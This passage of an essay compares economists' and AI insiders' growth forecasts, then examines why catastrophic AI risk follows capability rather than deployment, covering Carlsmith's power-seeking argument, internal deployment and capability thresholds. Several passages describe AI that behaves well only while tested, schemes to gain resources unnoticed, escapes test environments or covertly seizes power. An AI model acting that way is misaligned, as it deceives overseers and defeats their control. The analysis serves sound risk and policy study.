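| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62% / 60.6% | 60% / 57.7% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% annual growth for 2025 to 2029 was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. By 2050, annual growth of 3.5% would make the economy about 25% larger than growth of 2.5%. The fall in the labour force in the rapid scenario would also be large, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of it, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

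But these effects are modest for AI that can do most work better than people. No group's median growth forecast came near 10%, even for the late 2040s, though the median AI expert gave a 10% chance that growth would exceed 9.3% in that period in the rapid scenario.

The growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are a poor test of what capable AI would do, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 and most of that growth would happen before the capability arrived. The forecasts for the late 2040s are more informative, since firms would have had at least 14 years to adopt the AI described in the rapid scenario.

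### How much of the disagreement is about effects

Karger and colleagues divided the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 into four parts. About 84% of the variance came from individual economists' uncertainty about AI and growth. Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario was accounted for 0.3%. So about 98% of the disagreement between economists was about effects. In standard deviations, disagreement about effects came to about 0.6 percentage points of growth, and disagreement about capability came to about 0.08.

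They concluded that Cunningham was wrong about the main source of disagreement. Their method has some weaknesses, though.

For this calculation they merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so economists who disagreed only about which of the two was coming were counted as agreeing about capability. This probably hides a little disagreement. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a probability below 17%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Their median growth forecast was 0.6 points lower for slow progress than for moderate, so moving 43 percentage points of probability (the gap between 17% and 60%) from one scenario to the other changes the overall forecast by only about 0.26 points. By comparison, the middle half of economists' growth forecasts spanned a full point, from 2.0% to 3.0%.

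Respondents may also have interpreted the same scenario differently. Many assumed that AI would improve faster at cognitive work than at robotics, regardless of what the scenario said. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect because respondents departed from the scenario in similar ways.

The results for 2050 are harder to interpret because the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not how it changes over the next 20 years. Someone who expects AI to stall after 2030 and someone who expects it to keep improving will give different growth forecasts for the late 2040s, and the method classifies the whole difference as disagreement about AI's economic effects.

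The most important limitation is that the result depends on how much economists expect capability to affect growth. They expected the rapid scenario to raise growth by only about one percentage point, so even a big disagreement about its likelihood could hardly change their forecasts. If they had all expected it to add ten points, the same spread of probabilities would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, more than the 0.6 that came from disagreement about the scenario's effects.

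Karger et al. and Cunningham can therefore both be right about the forecasters they studied. People who think human-level AI would transform the economy, such as Erdil and Barnett, argue mostly about when it will arrive. Most economists in the survey doubt that it would transform the economy, so the arrival date matters little to them.

Disagreement about AI's economic effects seems to explain more of the gap between Amodei and the economists than disagreement about how quickly AI will advance. If the median economist became certain of the rapid scenario and changed nothing else, their growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise from 2.5% to 3.5%, still far below Amodei's 10–15%. Amodei may have in mind AI well beyond the rapid scenario, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may not capture the most extreme beliefs in the industry. But if AI that surpasses people at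 most tasks adds only one percentage point to growth, it is hard to see how still better AI would add seven or more.

A second survey supports this. In February 2026, LEAP asked its panellists some of the same questions. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, twice the figure in the first survey, but the median growth forecast for 2025 to 2029 was still 2.5%. The two panels contained different people, so this doesn't prove that individual economists would keep their growth forecasts the same if they came to think the rapid scenario more likely.

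### Lag or small effect?

An economist who expects little growth from very capable AI may think that firms will hardly use it, or that they will use it but gain little. The survey's question about the share of working hours in which people use generative AI helps to tell these views apart.

| Group | Hours with AI in 2050, rapid scenario | Annual growth, 2045–49, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 62% | 3.5% |
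| AI experts | 60% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 33% | 4.0% |

The economists' near-term forecasts are consistent with a lag between what AI can do and how much people use it. In the rapid scenario, they expected people to use AI in only 24.2% of working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024. By 2050, they expected slightly more use than AI experts did but much less growth. Superforecasters expected about half as much use as economists did, but faster growth. Differences in expected AI use therefore don't explain why the groups disagree about growth in the late 2040s.

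Hours of use are an imperfect measure because they leave out work that AI does unattended. AI experts may expect more of this work. If so, the disagreement is partly about how much work people will hand over to AI, which is a question of deployment.

### Incentives and blind spots

Incentives are a poor guide to what people believe about AGI and growth. AI companies do have a reason to forecast enormous growth, since they need investors to pay for data centres years before customers do. But Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, give unusually late dates for AGI. Imas doubts that growth will explode, yet he has co-written an essay for Google DeepMind's institute. Moll and Imas point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

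Moll and Imas think the main problem is that insiders extrapolate from what they see around them. An Anthropic employee who watches Claude do a quarter of the company's AI research under supervision might easily underestimate how different a hospital is from an AI lab. They also suggest that some insiders want the forecasts to be true, or find the mathematics of growth models too elegant to doubt.

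Economists have less incentive than the labs to skew their forecasts, but they are probably more cautious by habit. An economist who forecasts 2.5% growth alongside everyone else will suffer little embarrassment if growth turns out far higher, whereas one who wrongly forecasts 15% will be reminded of it for years. The survey may have strengthened this caution by displaying historical data prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues suspect that some respondents relied on that data too heavily.

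Some answers suggest that economists did not fully imagine the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms every paralegal and clerical worker by 2030 at no greater cost. They still expected white-collar jobs to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, almost the same as today, and the blue-collar share to fall from about 13% to 8%. They might have good reasons, such as demand for new kinds of office work. Superforecasters expected the white-collar share to fall to 16%, which seems more consistent with the scenario.

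Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from their list of especially well-known economists. The AI experts were staff and policy researchers, so the survey doesn't measure what the heads of AI companies believe.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Growth figures alone can't settle the argument, because weak AI and slow adoption both produce ordinary growth. The table combines growth figures with evidence from the earlier stages.

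| AI meets the rapid scenario by about 2030 | Firms use it widely soon afterwards | Growth in the following years | What it would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | About 2.5% | Different capabilities: the AI companies expected too much |
| Yes | No | About 2.5%, then faster once use spreads | Different stages |
| Yes | Yes | Up to 4–5% | Different effects, with the economists closer |
| Yes | Yes | Above 10% | Different effects, with Amodei closer |

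The second row is the hardest to confirm, because it takes years to find out whether growth will speed up later. Until then, the best evidence would come from firms that adopt AI early. If they become several times as productive as their competitors while national growth stays the same, slow diffusion is probably holding growth back. If they use AI for most of their work and gain only a little, AI's effect on productivity is itself small.

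Changes in economists' forecasts will also help explain the disagreement before growth data can. If AI matches the moderate or rapid descriptions and economists then raise their growth forecasts sharply, they must have been more doubtful about AI progress than they said in the survey. If their forecasts barely change, as the LEAP results suggest they will, the disagreement is about AI's economic effects.

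Moll has bet that annual American economic growth per person, after inflation, will stay below 15% through 2033. The bet is a good test of the most extreme forecasts, but it can't distinguish between most of the others. If growth reached 12%, Moll would win even though Amodei's forecast would look excellent and Moll and Imas's baseline far too low.

Unemployment could provide an earlier test. Amodei's 2025 warning covers the years to 2030. The economists in the survey expect unemployment of about 5% in that year, or 6% with rapid AI progress. A rate of 12% without an ordinary recession would be strong evidence that AI was affecting the economy faster than they expected. A rate of 5% would be weaker evidence against Amodei, because he only said that unemployment could reach 10–20%, and AI might have arrived later than he expected.

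## Why forecasts of catastrophic risk follow capability

Somebody could expect economic growth of 2.5% a year until 2050 and still worry about an AI catastrophe before 2035. These beliefs are compatible if a catastrophe doesn't require many customers. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some catastrophic harms need only a sufficiently capable system and somebody to run it.
2. Developers run their systems themselves before they sell them.
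3. The size of such a harm doesn't depend on the system's market share.
4. So the harm could happen before AI has any visible effect on the economy.

The harm *could* therefore come first, but its probability depends on other questions, such as whether the system would behave badly and whether people could stop it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a detailed version of the worry. He considers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make plans, and understand how power over people would help them carry out those plans. He argues that by 2070:

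1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will permanently disempower almost all of humanity.
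6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. His overall estimate was about 5% in April 2021, and he raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

None of the premises in Carlsmith's argument mentions economic growth or the number of firms that use AI. But capability alone isn't enough, because his argument also requires that somebody deploy the system. He defines deployment as the point at which a system leaves development and testing and begins to influence the real world, even if only through people who follow its instructions. A company that let an unreleased model direct its research would arguably have deployed it in this sense. RAND's second stage requires widely used products, so it could come years after deployment as Carlsmith defines it.

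He also allows for "unintentional deployment", in which a system gets out of its test environment and gains influence without anyone deciding to deploy it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached other organisations' computer systems. Those incidents were far from catastrophic, but they show that a system can affect outsiders before anyone decides to let it.

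Carlsmith worries less about AI that obviously misbehaves than about AI that behaves well while people are testing it, because people have little reason to deploy a system they can see is dangerous. If engineers couldn't build planes that stayed in the air, he writes, we would expect people not to fly, rather than to die in crashes all the time. Similarly, a cleaning robot that killed cats would not sell. But a system that understood that good test results lead to deployment might behave well in tests for that reason alone. Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer gets the profit from deploying first while everybody shares the risk.

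### Before the first customer

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that developers will use their most advanced systems internally first and may never sell them. One reason is that an AI able to replace AI researchers might be worth more to its developer than the revenue from selling it. Another is that any customer might be a competitor or help one.

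Public evidence about internal deployment is thin. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. These cases show that developers have had capable systems before the public did, but not that the gap is growing. A company that stopped selling AI would lose revenue that helps pay for its chips, though it could avoid this by selling a weaker model and keeping the best one for itself.

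Six months is short compared with the years that firms take to adopt AI. Even if developers sold every model on the day they finished it, most of the gap between capability and economic effects would remain. The argument therefore doesn't depend much on its second premise. Internal deployment matters mainly because of how developers may use the system and how little outsiders can see.

AI researchers often experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Developers don't offer these to the public. An internal system might also have access to the company's code and computing power to help train its successor. Stix and colleagues worry that a "scheming" system, one that secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could use this access to gain resources without anyone noticing. They have no public evidence about what permissions internal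 systems have, but Claude's part in Anthropic's own research shows that this kind of internal use already happens.

According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), most legal obligations begin only when a developer releases a system to others, and current rules require little disclosure about internal development and use. Public release also exposes a system to users and journalists, who often find problems that the company then fixes. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Regulators might therefore be able to cover internal use without new laws, though courts could disagree with that reading.

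### Whether danger or growth comes first

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, argues against using economic growth to date AI. He proposes that people who want to reduce AI risk should instead care about the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce it. This could be the day a powerful system goes into use, or it could come years earlier. More likely, it would be a long period in which people gradually lose influence.

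His main argument is that AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might come from different capabilities with different lags. Growth speeds up at date E plus lag e, where E is when AI becomes able to transform the economy. The point of no return comes at date D plus lag d, where D is when AI gains the dangerous capability. There is no obvious reason for the two to happen at the same time.

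An invented example shows how much depends on the lags.

| Event | Capability arrives | Lag | Event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth, with slow adoption | 2030 | 10 years | 2040 |
| Faster growth, with quick adoption | 2030 | 2 years | 2032 |
| Point of no return | 2034 | 1 year | 2035 |

With slow adoption, economic growth comes five years after AI becomes dangerous, even though AI was able to transform the economy four years before it became dangerous. With quick adoption, the growth comes three years before the danger and so serves as a warning. Anyone who expects slow adoption should therefore expect less economic warning, unless they think the danger depends on adoption too.

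Kokotajlo lists many ways in which AI could become dangerous before it transforms the economy. Political or military skills might be easier to develop than the skills needed to transform an economy. Governments in a cold war might keep their best AI off the market. AI might also become persuasive enough to damage public debate, which would make it harder to agree on how to govern AI.

One of his suggestions is that a dangerous use of AI may be worth far more than a worker's wage, whereas AI has to do a job for less than a wage before it can replace many workers. A political faction might pay $1 million a day for a single brilliant AI adviser. No firm would pay that for bookkeeping, because $365 million a year is enough to employ 7,300 people at $50,000 each.

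Reliability can also matter less. A criminal who can try a hundred times without getting caught may need only one success, whereas a firm can't use a bookkeeper that fails 99 times out of 100. But this doesn't apply to every danger. If a secret attempt to seize power had 20 steps, and each had a 95% chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan would go unnoticed only about 36% of the time. Takeover might require a more reliable system than most office work does.

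Kokotajlo points out that European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, while world economic growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. This is good evidence that a technological advantage can shift power long before it shifts world output. It is weaker evidence that AI could do so before wide deployment, because Europeans conquered other countries with large numbers of ships and guns. The conquest also took about two centuries, though Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years.

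Kokotajlo writes that a point of no return could come either before growth speeds up or years afterwards, although he said in a later comment that it would probably come before.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects economic growth to speed up first. In a 2018 essay, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring faster growth than any in economic history. As Sarma and colleagues summarise his reasoning, AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. On this view, developers will deploy each improvement, and people will see its effects, before the next big advance.

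If Christiano is right, weaker AI will transform the economy before the most dangerous systems exist, and governments will have a warning that is hard to miss. His view is compatible with the premise that one system in one laboratory could be dangerous.

The disagreement is largely about the deployment lag. Kokotajlo recalls that his essay did not convince Christiano, who said AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could then deploy each system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. This seems plausible for software but much less so for hospitals and factories, where approval or construction can take longer than the gap between two generations of AI.

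The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* makes a similar objection. If governments keep AI out of industries such as housing and medicine, very strong AI could exist without an economic boom. Gradual progress in AI would then fail Christiano's test for reasons unrelated to the speed of that progress. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that a new general-purpose technology may reduce output at first, as in the productivity J-curve.

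The evidence so far is mixed. By late 2026 AI was doing a substantial part of its developers' research but had barely affected national productivity, which fits Kokotajlo's account better than Christiano's. Christiano could still be right, because if the truly dangerous systems are ten years away, there is plenty of time for an economic boom before they arrive.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the first premise, arguing that worries about AGI and catastrophe often confuse capability with power. A system's capability is what it can do, but its power also depends on what people connect it to and let it control. On this view, there is no level of capability at which people automatically lose control.

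For example, a bookkeeping AI might have the skills to empty a company's bank account, but it couldn't do so if the bank required the owner's signature on every large payment. In a similar example, Carlsmith hires a contractor without giving him access to the company account. But he adds that if the contractor were better at hacking, this precaution might fail without Carlsmith knowing. Hacking and persuasion can themselves be used to gain power, so the distinction is less reassuring for them than for most skills.

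The objection does show that the first premise is too simple. Even an AI system that is excellent at hacking can do no harm if nobody runs it, or if it runs on an isolated computer. The relevant date is therefore when somebody first runs the system with enough access to do serious harm. That might still be long before the system affects the economy. For example, a developer has a strong reason to give its system computing power and code soon after building it, because the system can't do much AI research without them.

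The remaining disagreement is whether ordinary precautions would work against a system that is better at finding weaknesses than those guarding it. Nobody has enough experience with such systems to settle this.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI capabilities spread quickly between countries, so no country is likely to keep a decisive lead. This makes it less likely that one state or company could use AI to dominate the others. Fast spread is less reassuring about terrorism or crime, because more people could misuse the same capability.

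Their policy proposals follow from their view of risk. In the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend reducing uncertainty about AI and making society more resilient to catastrophes. They warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Resilience is useful whichever side is right. For example, a hospital that can restore its records from a backup is better protected against both a criminal with an AI tool and an AI that nobody controls.

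### Capability thresholds in practice

AI developers' safety policies already reflect the first premise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all call for stronger protections when a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Sarma and colleagues note that these triggers don't depend on whether a model counts as AGI, and that a system well short of AGI could be dangerous in areas such as cybersecurity or biology.

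OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how such a threshold works. In February 2026 the company treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model. It began releasing Astra two days later, but gave only a small group of testers its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

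OpenAI therefore changed how its own staff could use Astra almost four weeks before the first customer had it. A policy that took effect when sales began would not have covered those weeks, and one that took effect only when productivity statistics showed an effect would still not be in force.

The case also supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Astra's capability triggered the response, but the response was to limit who could use the model and for what. OpenAI evidently believed it could release a Critical model fairly safely by controlling access.

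These frameworks have obvious weaknesses. They are voluntary, and each company judges whether its own model has crossed a line when it has a financial stake in the answer. Tests can also miss a dangerous ability, particularly if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies extend the frameworks explicitly to internal use, test each system for scheming before staff start using it, and give selected government agencies a description of its capabilities and safeguards before internal deployment. Governments already regulate some other industries before a product is sold, including laboratory work with dangerous pathogens.

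### Harms that need many users

Many serious risks depend on wide use, and the third premise is false for them. For example, a single copy of a chatbot can't make a country's banks dependent on it. The table sorts some risks by the earliest stage at which they could become severe.

| Risk | What it requires | Earliest stage |
|---|---|---|
| A developer loses control of an AI that does its research | Internal use with a lot of access | Capability |
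| A small group uses an unreleased system to seize power | A capable system and a few people who control it | Capability |
| Somebody steals a model and uses it to help build a weapon | One copy and one determined group | Capability |
| Large numbers of people use AI for fraud | Cheap public access | Deployment |
| Persuasive AI damages public debate | Many users, but no effect on output | Deployment |
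| Banks or hospitals can no longer work without AI | Deep use in essential services | Late deployment |
| People gradually lose influence over major decisions | Use throughout government and business | Transformation |
| Mass unemployment | AI that does most work for less than a wage | Transformation |

AI persuasion, for example, needs a large audience but no economic boom. ChatGPT already has a large audience, while AI's effect on productivity is still hard to find. Even a risk that depends on mass use can therefore arise before AI has a clear effect on GDP.

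People could gradually lose influence without any AI system disobeying them. A government might use AI first to draft its budget, then to choose between programmes, and later to evaluate whether they worked. Officials could still overrule it at every step, but after 20 years few might know enough to do so. Slow diffusion would postpone this danger and give people more time to notice it.

Accidents inside a laboratory are different because they can happen before a system affects the economy. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year its developer uses it. If it takes three years to affect the economy, the chance of a catastrophe before then is about 3%. If it takes 15 years, the chance is about 14%. Slower diffusion leaves the annual risk unchanged, but more of the total risk comes before the economic effects.

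Some versions of Carlsmith's scenario also depend on wide use. He thinks that many systems, each posing a small risk, could together cause a catastrophe, and he doesn't assume that a single system takes over the world. In the version with many systems, the date when firms start using thousands of them matters more than the date of the first one.

### When to act

For risks that begin with capability, governments need to examine systems before release. Sarma and colleagues say this requires trusted access to unreleased models and staff with the technical skill to test them. They recommend planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because starting a testing programme too early does much less harm than being unprepared for a dangerous capability.

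This reasoning supports testing more strongly than it supports restrictions. Premature regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and it can hold back AI tools that defenders would use against attackers. Sarma and colleagues also doubt that governments can choose capability thresholds in advance and act on them automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them changed policy dramatically. A threshold may therefore work better as a reason to investigate than as an automatic ban. They suggest reassessing long timelines if, for example, AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. At Anthropic, the share of research that Claude led rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months. That isn't quite the same measure, but a government that wanted to prepare before the 50% mark might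 have only months.

Labour policy can usually wait for changes in employment and wages, so RAND ties it to the third stage. But Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance and more retraining places take years of legislative and administrative work. They recommend setting these up before unemployment rises, and warn that ordinary retraining may not be enough if AI automates many kinds of office work at once. So a government might reasonably start preparing when AI first becomes able to do a large share of jobs, and start spending heavily when workers begin to lose their jobs.

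To decide when to act on mass misuse and dependence, governments need to know how many people use AI and what they let it do. Neither a laboratory test nor a GDP figure is a good trigger for these risks. A bank regulator, for example, could ask banks how much of their payment processing relies on a single AI supplier. If a quarter of the banks relied on the same supplier, the regulator could require each of them to show that it can still make payments for a week without that supplier.
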